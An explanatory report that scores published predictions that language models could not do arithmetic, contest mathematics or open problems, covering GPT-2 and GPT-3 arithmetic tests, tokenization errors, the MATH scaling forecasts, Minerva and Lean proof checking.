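# Predictions that language models could not do serious mathematics, and how they turned out

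## What the predictions were about and how they are scored

Since 2020, linguists, computer scientists, mathematicians and forecasters have made dated predictions that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, would fail at some kind of mathematics. In 2020 two computational linguists argued that no model that learns from text alone could work out three plus five. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Several independent proof checkers accepted it within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

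Later results proved some of the sceptics badly wrong. But some claims were only about the models of 2021, and a better model in 2026 does not make those false. Other claims covered every language model that anyone would ever build. Telling the two kinds apart takes a little knowledge of how the models work and close attention to what people wrote.

### From predicting text to solving problems

A language model is a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it returns a probability for each token (word piece) that might come next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the formula again. Chatbots produce all their text by repeating this process.

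Pretraining sets the parameters by having the network predict the next token at every point in a huge body of existing text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the true token would have scored slightly higher. GPT-2, which OpenAI built in 2019, learned from millions of web pages, and Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) reported that it began to pick up tasks such as question answering and translation without explicit training in them. The procedure does not reward truth as such. *When machines do math*, a mathematician's article in The Indian Express, describes a model's output as "statistically plausible, not necessarily correct". Much of the scepticism starts here, because a page can look exactly like mathematics and still contain a wrong step that invalidates the argument.

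Models often do better at mathematics when they write out their working before they answer. This working is called chain of thought. It helps because each token the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one, so later steps can build on earlier ones. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a model with six billion parameters got 20.6% of school problems right when it wrote full solutions, and 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer straight away. But in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found that on harder contest problems, models at the time did worse if they wrote out a solution first, presumably because so much of what they wrote was wrong.

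Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems. The model tries each problem many times, some kind of check scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better-scoring ones more likely. Laboratories use it to turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, which writes long working before it answers. Because there are so many attempts, each one must take little effort to score, and that shaped what the models became good at. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, pointed out in mid-2025 that this training leaned heavily on problems with short answers, which a program can mark by simple comparison. People disagree about whether a model still counts as a language model after a great deal of this training, and some verdicts on the predictions depend on the answer.

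A model can also hand part of a problem to another program, such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a search engine. This is called tool use, and researchers were already using it in 2021. The models that Cobbe and colleagues trained that year often made arithmetic errors, so the researchers put specially marked calculations into the training solutions. Whenever a model wrote such a mark during a test, a calculator supplied the result in place of the model's own guess. The paper's scores are therefore for a model with a calculator, and they don't show whether the model could multiply without one.

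### What a check in Lean establishes

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) uses "formalize" to mean rewriting a proof as code that Lean can verify. A small part of the software, the kernel, then tests whether every step follows from the axioms and from what came before. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* stresses how different this is from a statistical AI model, because the checker takes everything literally and accepts no gaps.

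Lean's website gives a short example, the ancient theorem that there are infinitely many primes. For any whole number n, multiplying together all the numbers from 1 to n and adding 1 gives a number that has a prime factor. That factor must be larger than n, because dividing the number by anything from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1. So there is always a prime larger than n. A human reader would accept without proof that the number has a prime factor, but in Lean someone has to prove that step too.

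Lean does not check whether the theorem in the code is the theorem people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. The statement looks right, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though no proof of it would pass. It is worse when a slip makes the statement easier to prove than the real theorem, because a valid proof then establishes the wrong thing.

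The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore went through four conditions for the Riemann proof. The Lean statement has to match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, the code has to compile, the final theorem has to be that exact statement, and a sound checker has to accept the proof. The checker's soundness can't be taken for granted either. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026), who created Lean, points to two reports from August 2026 of bugs in the kernel itself. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so anyone can run the same proof through several.

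Forecasters seldom say whether a model may consult a proof checker such as Lean while it searches for a proof, or whether the checker may only verify the finished proof. Consulting Lean during the search is tool use, while verification afterward gives the model no help.

### Five levels of mathematics

The predictions concern five levels of mathematics, which differ in how one marks them as much as in how hard they are.

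Arithmetic is the lowest level. Hendrycks and colleagues reproduce a sample problem from an older test set: divide 1136975704 by −142121963. The answer, −8, can be found by long division, a known procedure that leaves nothing to decide.

In school word problems, the arithmetic is easy and the hard part is working out which calculations to do. The standard collection is GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021 with about 8,500 problems of two to eight steps each. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. That makes 8 dozen, or 96, cookies, so each person gets 6. Cobbe and colleagues say a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem in the set.

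Contest problems with a final answer require some ingenuity. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 12,500 of them from American high-school competitions into a test set called MATH. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different pairs he can choose. He can take two yellows, which gives one pair, or two different colours out of four, which gives six, so the answer is 7. The problems from one of the contests, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), are in the hardest of the set's five difficulty levels. People also find the set hard. The researchers gave 20 of the problems to a few university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and one with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) got 18.

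A program can mark all of this instantly because it only compares the last line with an answer key. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some of their models' solutions reached the correct number through faulty reasoning. Because the program doesn't check the reasoning, such solutions score the same as sound ones.

Proof problems close that loophole. At the IMO, contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems, and expert graders give each written solution between 0 and 7 points. Even when a problem asks for a number, the correct number alone earns at most 1 point, as Epoch AI explains. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which helps to select the American team, has the same format. Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO is typical of the hardest kind. It asked for a proof that every function with a certain property must also have a second one, and for the smallest value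 that a certain bound can take. Excellent AIME scores don't show whether a model can write such a proof.

Open problems are those that nobody has solved when the work begins. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and specialists failed to settle it for 80 years. Because an open problem has no answer key or model solution, a claimed result has to convince experts who read it or pass a check by a proof-checking program such as Lean.

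### Reading a prediction

This report scores each prediction as its author published it, taking into account its date and any deadline. It does not score predictions that people only recalled later. For example, the mathematician in The Indian Express remembers assuming, when ChatGPT was new, that language models were incapable of original mathematical thinking, an assumption that "has not aged well". That assumption can't be scored without a text from the time showing what would have counted as original.

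A prediction with a deadline, such as "not before 2030", can come true, but a prediction of "never" can only fail or stay open. One success refutes it, and no number of failures can confirm it.

The predictions also differ in scope. Claims that a particular model cannot do something are often worded almost the same as claims that no such model ever will. When Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that making models larger "is not currently solving MATH", they were describing the present. In the same paper, they forecast that bigger versions of the models of the day "will not solve our task in the foreseeable future". That forecast was conditional ("if trends continue") and concerned only size, so success from new training methods would not disprove it. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that "autoregressive models have no mechanism to correct their own errors". An autoregressive model produces each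 token from the tokens before it. The claim gives no date and names no model, so on its face it covers every autoregressive model, including those not yet built.

The kind of system a prediction covers also matters. AlphaProof, a Google system that includes a language model, produces only Lean proofs. Together with a separate geometry program, it solved four of the six problems of the 2024 IMO. So anyone who said in early 2025 that no AI could solve olympiad problems was already wrong, but someone who said that general-purpose language models could not write good olympiad proofs in English had a much better case. If a prediction applies only to models working without tools, a result that depended on tools does not refute it. If it doesn't mention tools, the scorer has to interpret it from what the author was arguing, and say so.

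Whether a forecast that AI will "solve" a problem has come true depends on what counts as solving it. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* explains that the institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. A forecast that AI would help to prove a Millennium problem by the end of 2026 would have come true if a machine-checked proof was enough, but could not have if the institute had to recognise the proof, because the two years of scrutiny alone run to late 2028. A forecast about AI working unaided would need different evidence, because Alpöge says that he steered Claude towards the right approach.

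With the wording settled, a prediction gets one of five verdicts, on results up to December 2026:

- It *failed* if a system of the kind it covered did what it ruled out, within the time and under the conditions it set. A report on current models that was wrong on the day also belongs here.
- It *held* if its deadline passed, or the models it spoke of arrived, and the failure it foretold is what the tests found.
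- It was *true when made, later overtaken* if it described the models of its day correctly and later ones do better. The author made no mistake.
- It is *undecided* if its deadline lies ahead, if it said "never" and nothing has yet broken it, or if the evidence is still in dispute.
- It is *too vague to score* if no result could count against it. Claims that models do not "really" reason usually end up here, unless the author attached a test.

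Optimists get the same treatment, and so do laboratories that announce a success.

Shortly before the IMO of July 2025, Epoch AI wrote that "LLMs in particular struggle with proofs." (LLM stands for large language model.) This was accurate for the models of that summer, since the best general-purpose ones could solve two of the six problems on that year's USAMO. Within weeks, Google's Gemini Deep Think, working in ordinary language, solved five of the six IMO problems, and the olympiad's coordinators gave its proofs 35 points out of 42. The sentence therefore scores as true when made, later overtaken, if it is read as a report on the models of the time, but as a failure if it is read as a claim about LLMs in general.

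The six words alone could be a report or a prediction, but the surrounding text shows that they were a report. Epoch AI traced the weakness to the short-answer problems used in training, which a laboratory can change, and gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems that same month. It would not have given those odds if it had thought the task impossible. The 60% is itself a prediction and needs a separate score.

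## The claim that language models cannot do arithmetic, and the errors that remain

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) prompted GPT-2 five times with "Three plus five equals". Four of the completions gave wrong numbers (seven, six, ten and five), and one gave no number. Bender and Koller concluded that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM". The five failures support the claim about GPT-2. The extension to "any pure LM" is a prediction with no end date, and it rests on an argument that takes up most of the paper.

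### The argument from form

By form, Bender and Koller mean the part of language that anyone can observe, such as marks on a page. By meaning, they mean a relation between form and something outside language, chiefly what the speaker wants to get across. A language model, in their definition, is "any system trained only on the task of string prediction". Applied to arithmetic, the argument goes like this:

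1. A language model learns from form and nothing else.
2. Meaning links form to something outside language.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to recover that link, however much of it there is.
4. Arithmetic requires the link, because a solver has to interpret the words in an external world, "the world of arithmetic".

So no pure language model can do arithmetic.

Bender and Koller support the third step with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands write to each other by telegraph, and a very clever octopus taps the cable. It learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk. But when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. Bender and Koller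 argue that listening for longer wouldn't help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

That last point makes the argument testable on sums, because there are infinitely many of those too. A model that can only memorise should do well on the sums that are common in its training text and fail on nearly all the others.

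### GPT-3

The test came almost at once. In May 2020, two months before the conference where Bender and Koller's paper appeared, OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3. The model had learned only to predict text, with no special training in arithmetic, so it was a pure language model in their sense. OpenAI's researchers gave it 2,000 random problems of each of ten kinds and accepted only exact answers. In the main test, each prompt began with some solved examples. *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) also lists the scores for prompts without any. In rounded figures:

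| Task | No examples in the prompt | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 77% | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58% | 99% |
| Three-digit addition | 34% | 80% |
| Four-digit addition | 4% | 26% |
| Five-digit addition | under 1% | 9% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 20% | 29% |

Bender and Koller allow that explicit cues in a prompt might give a model something beyond pure form, so a defender of their claim could discount the right-hand column. But the left-hand column shows 77% accuracy on two-digit sums without any examples, which is far better than GPT-2's guesses.

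Memorisation is unlikely to explain GPT-3's score of 80% on three-digit addition. GPT-3 could surely have memorised three plus five, since the web must contain that sum many times, but there are about a million three-digit sums. The researchers searched the training data for the 2,000 they had used, written with a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. The search would have missed other layouts, such as figures in a column, but for memorisation to explain the score, it would have had to miss nearly all the sums that were there. The researchers also found that GPT-3 often went wrong by failing to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculation rather than recall.

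Still, if GPT-3 had learned the general method, its accuracy would not have dropped from 100% on two-digit numbers to 9% on five-digit ones. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that models of that generation did better on numbers that appear often in text. GPT-3 seems to have got some answers from memory and others by unreliable calculation.

That is enough to show that the prediction about "any pure LM" failed. The evidence was public before the conference took place.

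It is less clear which premise to reject. The first two are close to definitions, so the choice is between the third and the fourth. Someone could reject the third by arguing that a large body of text, full of worked sums, contains enough information to learn what numbers are. Another objection, this time to the fourth, is that adding doesn't require meaning, because the rule that turns "48 plus 76" into "124" is a pattern in strings, and a pocket calculator follows it without understanding anything. Bender and Koller could drop the fourth premise and keep their main thesis. They consider a similar concession for translation, writing that if models that learn from unpaired texts in two languages ever matched the best translation systems, it might turn out that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. But each task they concede doesn't require meaning makes their theory less useful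 for predicting what a language model will fail at.

GPT-2's failure at arithmetic depended on how the numbers were written. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes a GPT-2 model that researchers trained further on arithmetic problems with the numbers split into digits. The model learned to add and subtract four- and five-digit numbers with high accuracy, but it did not learn to multiply.

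### Marcus and the multiplication table

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, described similar tests of GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, a 2020 essay in The Gradient. When he prompted the model with a story about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, it gave the total as five. For one cookie on each of four plates, it gave "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". According to Marcus, Facebook's chief AI scientist had dismissed the problem as peculiar to numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network on. Marcus replied that GPT-2 did just as badly on questions about people, places and causes.

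Later work that split numbers into digits showed that the man from Facebook was right about the numbers. But Marcus had been more careful than Bender and Koller. He wrote that the approach had failed "so far" and that it was time to consider investing in others. His essay's claim about arithmetic was true when he made it but later became outdated.

Marcus returned to the subject in 2024 in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, where he compared a language model to a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and is no help with 13 × 14. He wrote that models were markedly better at multiplying four-digit numbers than six-digit numbers, and better on problems that had appeared in their training data. He added that they "aren't literally lookup tables" and generalise modestly.

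The observation about four and six digits was correct, and it still holds for models that answer straight away. But it is weak evidence for the comparison to a lookup table, because people are also worse at six digits than at four, since long multiplication then takes 36 single-digit products instead of 16. A lookup table would differ from a person in that its accuracy would depend strongly on which problems were in the training text.

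Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, looked for that dependence in Qwen2.5, a family of models in seven sizes. For each multiplication problem, Sato counted how often it appears in C4, a large collection of web text, and correlated the count with whether the model got the answer right. The correlation was 0.27 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest. Some of that drop is a ceiling effect, because the largest model gets 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, which leaves few errors to correlate. C4 is also only a proxy for the models' actual training data. Even so, the small models seem to rely on memorized products much more than the large ones do.

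In the same essay, Marcus wrote that language models are "simply never going to work reliably". He gave no figure for what would count as reliable, so this prediction is too vague to score.

### Why a long product is hard to write straight down

After experimental systems from Google and OpenAI had reached gold-medal scores at the July 2025 IMO, Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* showed a screenshot in which ChatGPT multiplied 4596 by 4859 and got 22,325,364 instead of 22,331,964. The first three digits and the last two are correct, the three in between are wrong, and the answer is off by only 0.03%.

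On paper, a person would do it in four rows and then add them up:

- 4596 × 9 = 41,364
- 4596 × 50 = 229,800
- 4596 × 800 = 3,676,800
- 4596 × 4000 = 18,384,000
- Total: 22,331,964

The first few digits and the last digit of 4596 × 4859 are easy to get without doing the full multiplication. Rounding to 4600 × 4860 gives about 22.36 million, which supplies the first three digits, and 6 × 9 = 54 supplies the last. The thousands digit depends on ten of the sixteen single-digit products. Four of them fall in its column (4 × 9, 5 × 5, 9 × 8 and 6 × 4, which add up to 157), and the other six produce the 14 carried over from the columns to the right. The total is 171, so one writes 1 and carries 17.

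A model that answers straight away writes the number from left to right, so it must produce the leading digits before it has worked through, in writing, the columns whose carries they depend on. It can also do little computation before it answers. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Show Your Work* that the network has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot spend more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one before it produces its output.

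Tokens make arithmetic harder. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-rithmetic* that OpenAI's GPT-5 receives a long number in groups of three digits from the left, with any leftover digits in a shorter final group. It would therefore receive 4596 as 459 and 6, and 4859 as 485 and 9. The token 459 stands for 4590 in 4596, but it would stand for 45900 in 45912. The network receives each token as a single vocabulary entry, not as separate digits, so it has to learn from examples that 459 ends in a 9.

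Models can avoid most of these problems by writing out their working. Nye and colleagues trained models to write the steps of a sum on what they called a scratchpad before giving the answer. For 29 + 57, the model starts at the right and adds 9 and 7 to get 16. It writes 6 and carries 1, then adds 2, 5 and the carried 1 to get 8. Each line needs only one small calculation and the carry from the line before. The researchers also put spaces between the digits so that each digit was a separate token.

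Researchers trained models on sums of up to eight digits and then tested them on sums with nine and ten digits. Models trained to give only the answer failed completely on the longer sums. Models with a scratchpad, where they wrote out each step, could do some of them, and larger models did better. On a harder task, working out the value of a polynomial such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, a trained model scored 31.8% without a scratchpad and 50.7% with one, so it still got about half of the polynomials wrong.

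Written working greatly improved arithmetic in at least one of the reasoning models of 2025. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports how often models matched the correct result to 15 significant digits. Between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, GPT-5 rose from 14.2% to 97.8% in multiplication and from 6.6% to 91.4% in division. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gained much less, from 20.6% to 42.2% in multiplication, so room for written working is evidently not enough unless the model uses it well.

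A model that writes out its working can also check its answer. Marcus had called the inability of language models to "sanity-check their own work" perhaps their deepest problem, and the criticism was fair for a model that produces only a number. An old schoolroom check, which compares remainders after division by 9, would have caught ChatGPT's mistake. Divided by 9, the numbers 4596 and 4859 leave remainders of 6 and 8. Their product must then leave the same remainder as 48, which is 3, but ChatGPT's answer of 22,325,364 leaves 0.

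### The errors of 2025 and 2026

Popular Science doesn't say which ChatGPT model it used, and the systems that did well at the IMO were experimental, so the screenshot doesn't show an olympiad-level system failing at multiplication. GPT-5.2 is a better example. Bie and colleagues cite a researcher's report that it solved an open problem from a 2022 conference. In January 2026, Sato tested the same model on elementary tasks without tools and told it to reply with only the integer.

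GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right, then gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. Sato's measure stops at the first error, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5.2 goes wrong beyond that point, and a slightly different prompt could change where the first error occurs. Even so, answers given without written working have improved a great deal since 2020, when GPT-3 got 29% of two-digit products right.

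Small models are still weak at multiplication. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave nearly 17,000 multiplication problems to five open models with between roughly one and three billion parameters. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, got 66.6% right when neither number had more than two digits and 26.5% when both had three. Google's Gemma-4-E2B got 40% right on pairs of two-digit numbers, but only 0.8% when multiplying a three-digit number by a four-digit one.

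Much larger models still make mistakes in addition if the numbers are long enough. Bie and colleagues at Google asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add pairs of numbers with one to 100 digits, testing 100 pairs at each length. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that worked without code, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. The prompt asked for only the answer, and other prompts did not help significantly.

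Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude's errors, 92.4% of Gemini's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. One is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. A model that shifts 555555 one place to the left before adding 123456 gets 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. The other, which the researchers call a close carry error, happens when a column adds up to exactly 9 and the model carries a 1 anyway, or adds up to exactly 10 and the model fails to carry. In 11 + 19, for example, a model that fails to carry would start its answer with a 2 instead of a 3.

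Some of the remaining errors barely involve arithmetic. GPT-5.2 told Sato that the string 11000 contains an odd number of 1s, and that a string of 11 brackets was balanced, although an odd number of brackets can never pair off. Other models miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Tokenization probably explains much of this. OpenAI's researchers noted in 2020 that GPT-3's tokens averaged about 0.7 words each, so tasks involving letters required breaking tokens apart, and GPT-3 could not reverse the letters of a word. If GPT-5.2 splits digits as GPT-5 does, it receives 11000 as two tokens, 110 and 00.

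Decimals are another source of errors. Bie and colleagues mention a user's report that a chat version of GPT-5 could not solve 5.9 = x + 5.11. The answer is 0.79, but 5.11 looks larger than 5.9 if the digits after the decimal point are read as whole numbers, since 11 is more than 9. The same misreading gives the wrong answer to whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, a question chat models became notorious for getting wrong. A likely source of the confusion is that 9.11 comes after 9.9 in software versions and chapter numbers.

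### How models add

Bolton and colleagues review several studies of how language models add numbers internally. One from 2024 found that models represent numbers with waves of different lengths, which can be pictured as a set of dials. One dial turns once every 10 numbers and so shows the last digit, another turns once every 2 and shows whether the number is odd or even, and a very slow one shows roughly how big the number is. In that study, some parts of the network worked out the approximate size of the answer while others handled the exact remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark later found that models place numbers along a helix, which combines a circle with a line, and add two numbers by combining their helices.

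Other work supports parts of this account. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes attempts to read the first digit of a model's answer from its internal state during a three-digit sum. A probe for a straight-line pattern failed, but a probe for a circular one did much better. According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), models handle each digit position separately, even when a three-digit number is a single token.

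Machinery like this would produce answers of about the right size with the right last digit and errors in the middle, as happened with 4596 × 4859. Nobody has examined ChatGPT's workings on that problem, so the match is only suggestive, but Bolton and colleagues found much the same in Qwen3.5-2B, whose wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one in 92.7% of cases, against about 44% by chance. It looks as if the mechanism that tracks parity kept working while the others made errors. The effect was weaker in other Qwen models and absent from Llama and Gemma, perhaps because those two made so many mistakes that they were close to guessing.

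None of this is the method taught in school. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) found that Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, had not learned one general procedure for adding numbers of different lengths. Bie and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues, who traced simple sums to several separate mechanisms, each of which is flawed but pushes the model towards the right answer.

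### No concept of number, or poor mental arithmetic?

Sceptics take the remaining errors as evidence that a model has no concept of number and only imitates the look of a calculation. Others think the errors are like the slips people make in mental arithmetic. These views lead to different expectations.

If models only imitate, their accuracy should depend mainly on how often a problem appears in text. Their wrong answers should have little relation to the right ones, and writing out the steps should not help much with unfamiliar problems, because the steps would be imitation too. If their errors are like human slips, they should become more common with more digits and carries, usually be close to the right answer, and largely disappear when the model writes out its working.

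The comparison with people explains most of these points better. Bolton and colleagues found that products without carries were the easiest. Sato found that carrying hurts the large Qwen2.5 models more than the small ones, as we would expect if the large models calculate and the small ones remember. In the largest model, 90% of the errors were off by a multiple of ten between 10 and 100, which is what a slip in long multiplication tends to produce. The figure was already 58% for the smallest model, though, so this evidence is weaker than the 90% alone suggests. GPT-5's jump from 14.2% to 97.8% is also hard to explain by imitation alone.

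The close carry errors also look more like lapses than ignorance. Bie and colleagues found that many of them fit a simple model in which each close carry has the same independent chance of going wrong, an assumption also behind the theory that errors compound over long chains of reasoning. The models get most carries right and miss some apparently at random, whereas a pupil who didn't know about carrying would get every one wrong.

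But the models' mistakes differ from a person's. GPT-5 adds long numbers more accurately when their length is a multiple of three, because then there is no short token at the end. People aren't better at adding 60-digit numbers than 59-digit ones. When Claude Opus 4.1 misaligns two numbers, it is usually by three places, the width of one of its tokens, whereas the Gemini models, which appear to have a token for each digit, usually misalign them by one. Anyone who could multiply every pair of numbers up to 126 in their head would also have no trouble counting the 1s in 11000. Bie and colleagues describe the models' behavior as "neither strictly human-like nor purely compositional", which seems right.

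A sceptic can still argue that a model with perfect arithmetic would only have learned to manipulate symbols, as a pupil can learn long division without understanding it. The sceptic may be right, but the claim in this form is too vague to score as right or wrong.

If the errors come from tokenization and hasty answers, elementary failures should become rare once models have time to work, whereas new ones should keep appearing if models lack something deeper. GPT-5's scores at full reasoning favour the first prediction. Sato's brackets favour the second, because GPT-5.2 often misjudged them in January 2026 even in its reasoning mode, where it had enough room to count.

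## The claim that larger models alone would not learn mathematics

GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and was far better at arithmetic. Scores on most other language tasks also rose steadily as models grew. In March 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that contest mathematics did not follow this pattern. The models they tested solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems in their MATH dataset. Even on the easiest of the five difficulty levels, the best model solved only about 15%. When they showed a GPT-2 model the entire worked solution except for the final answer, it still got only about 40% of the answers right.

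"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" estimated that, if scores kept rising with model size at the same rate, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to get 40% of the dataset's problems right. Nobody could build such a model, so the paper concluded that "we will likely need new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community".

### Where the 10³⁵ comes from

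The estimate assumes a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of percentage points. Two of the published scores are enough to reproduce it. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9%. A fifteenfold increase in size therefore added 1.5 points, which works out at about 1.28 points for each tenfold increase. For a model with N parameters, the trend is:

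accuracy (%) = 6.9 + 1.28 × log₁₀(N ÷ 1.5 billion)

To reach 40%, the second term has to add another 33.1 points, which takes about 26 tenfold increases in model size. Starting from 1.5 billion parameters, that gives roughly 10³⁵ parameters, about 570 billion trillion times the size of GPT-3.

An extrapolation this long is very sensitive to its starting points. The same set of results includes two GPT-3 models that were given only a few solved problems in the prompt. The one with 13 billion parameters scored 3.0% and the one with 175 billion scored 5.2%. A line through those two points reaches 40% at about 10²⁹ parameters, a million times fewer. Both figures are impractically large, so the conclusion holds whichever is right, as long as nothing except model size changes.

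The researchers already had evidence that training on mathematics exercises could help. They had built a training set called AMPS, with over 100,000 exercises from the teaching site Khan Academy and about five million that they generated with the program Mathematica. After training on AMPS, a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters did about as well as a GPT-3 model 130 times its size that had not trained on it.

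Seven months later, Cobbe and colleagues made a similar estimate for the school word problems in GSM8K. Again assuming a log-linear trend, they calculated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to get 80% right. GPT-3 at its existing size would probably need at least a hundred times as many training problems to reach the same score. They acknowledged that the extrapolation was naive, and used it to argue for methods that would make better use of model size and data.

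"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" proposed adding a verifier, a second model that estimates whether a solution is correct. The first model writes 100 solutions to a problem, and the verifier picks the one it rates highest. This raised scores by about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

### The forecasts for 2022 to 2025

*Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) reviews forecasts of the best score on MATH, a dataset Steinhardt helped create. He and his colleagues commissioned the forecasts in 2021. Forecasters competed for prize money on the platform Hypermind by predicting the best score by the end of June in each of the next four years. The table compares their central estimates with the results. Where no exact figure for the date is at hand, it gives the last known record as a minimum, since a record cannot fall.

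| Date | Forecast made in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

Even these forecasts had seemed high to Steinhardt. He had expected MATH to stay hard for some time and was surprised that anyone thought models would solve half of its problems by 2025.

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model that Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. The forecasters had expected the record to rise by about 6 points in the first year. It rose by 43, nearly reaching their estimate for 2025 three years early.

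The first result depended partly on luck, because Google released Minerva on the day the forecast came due. If it had waited a day, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. But they would then have missed by almost 49 points the following June.

The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question. The platform also limited how much uncertainty they could express. Neither problem applied to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record whom Steinhardt paid separately to predict the best score in 2026. They gave only about a one in four chance that it would exceed the score Minerva reached in 2022.

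Some forecasters remained too cautious after Minerva. In a 2022 tournament, participants predicted the best MATH score for 2024, and many updated their forecasts that autumn, months after Google announced Minerva. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists gave the actual outcome a 21.4% chance, and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting events in general, gave it 9.3%.

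Others adjusted better and could predict progress reasonably well once they knew which methods worked. In July 2022, Steinhardt published a forecast for June 2023, based partly on a list of improvements researchers could make, such as training on more mathematical text. The result was close to the middle of his range and well within the range that users of the forecasting site Metaculus had given.

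### What Minerva changed

Lewkowycz and colleagues started with PaLM, a general language model that Google had already trained in three sizes. They trained it further, still by next-token prediction, on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Programs that prepare web pages for training often remove formulas along with the formatting code, so the researchers made sure to keep the formulas.

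Minerva also wrote out its working. Each prompt contained four problems with worked solutions, and the model continued in the same style. It had no calculator or other tool.

The researchers got their highest scores by adding majority voting. The largest model attempted each problem 64 times, and its most common final answer was the one scored. This helps because a problem usually has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones. If a model is right in 20 of 64 attempts and its 44 mistakes are spread over a dozen different answers, the right answer will probably be the most common.

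The researchers' results for all three sizes make it possible to separate the effect of size from the effects of mathematical text and voting:

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva (with mathematical text) | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Making PaLM almost 70 times larger added 7.3 points. Training the smallest model on mathematical text and taking a vote among its answers added 23.9, putting it well above the largest PaLM. Doing both added 48.8 points, considerably more than the sum of the two separate gains. The table may understate the effect of size, because the largest Minerva was trained on only 26 billion tokens in the mathematical stage, while the middle one was trained on 109 billion.

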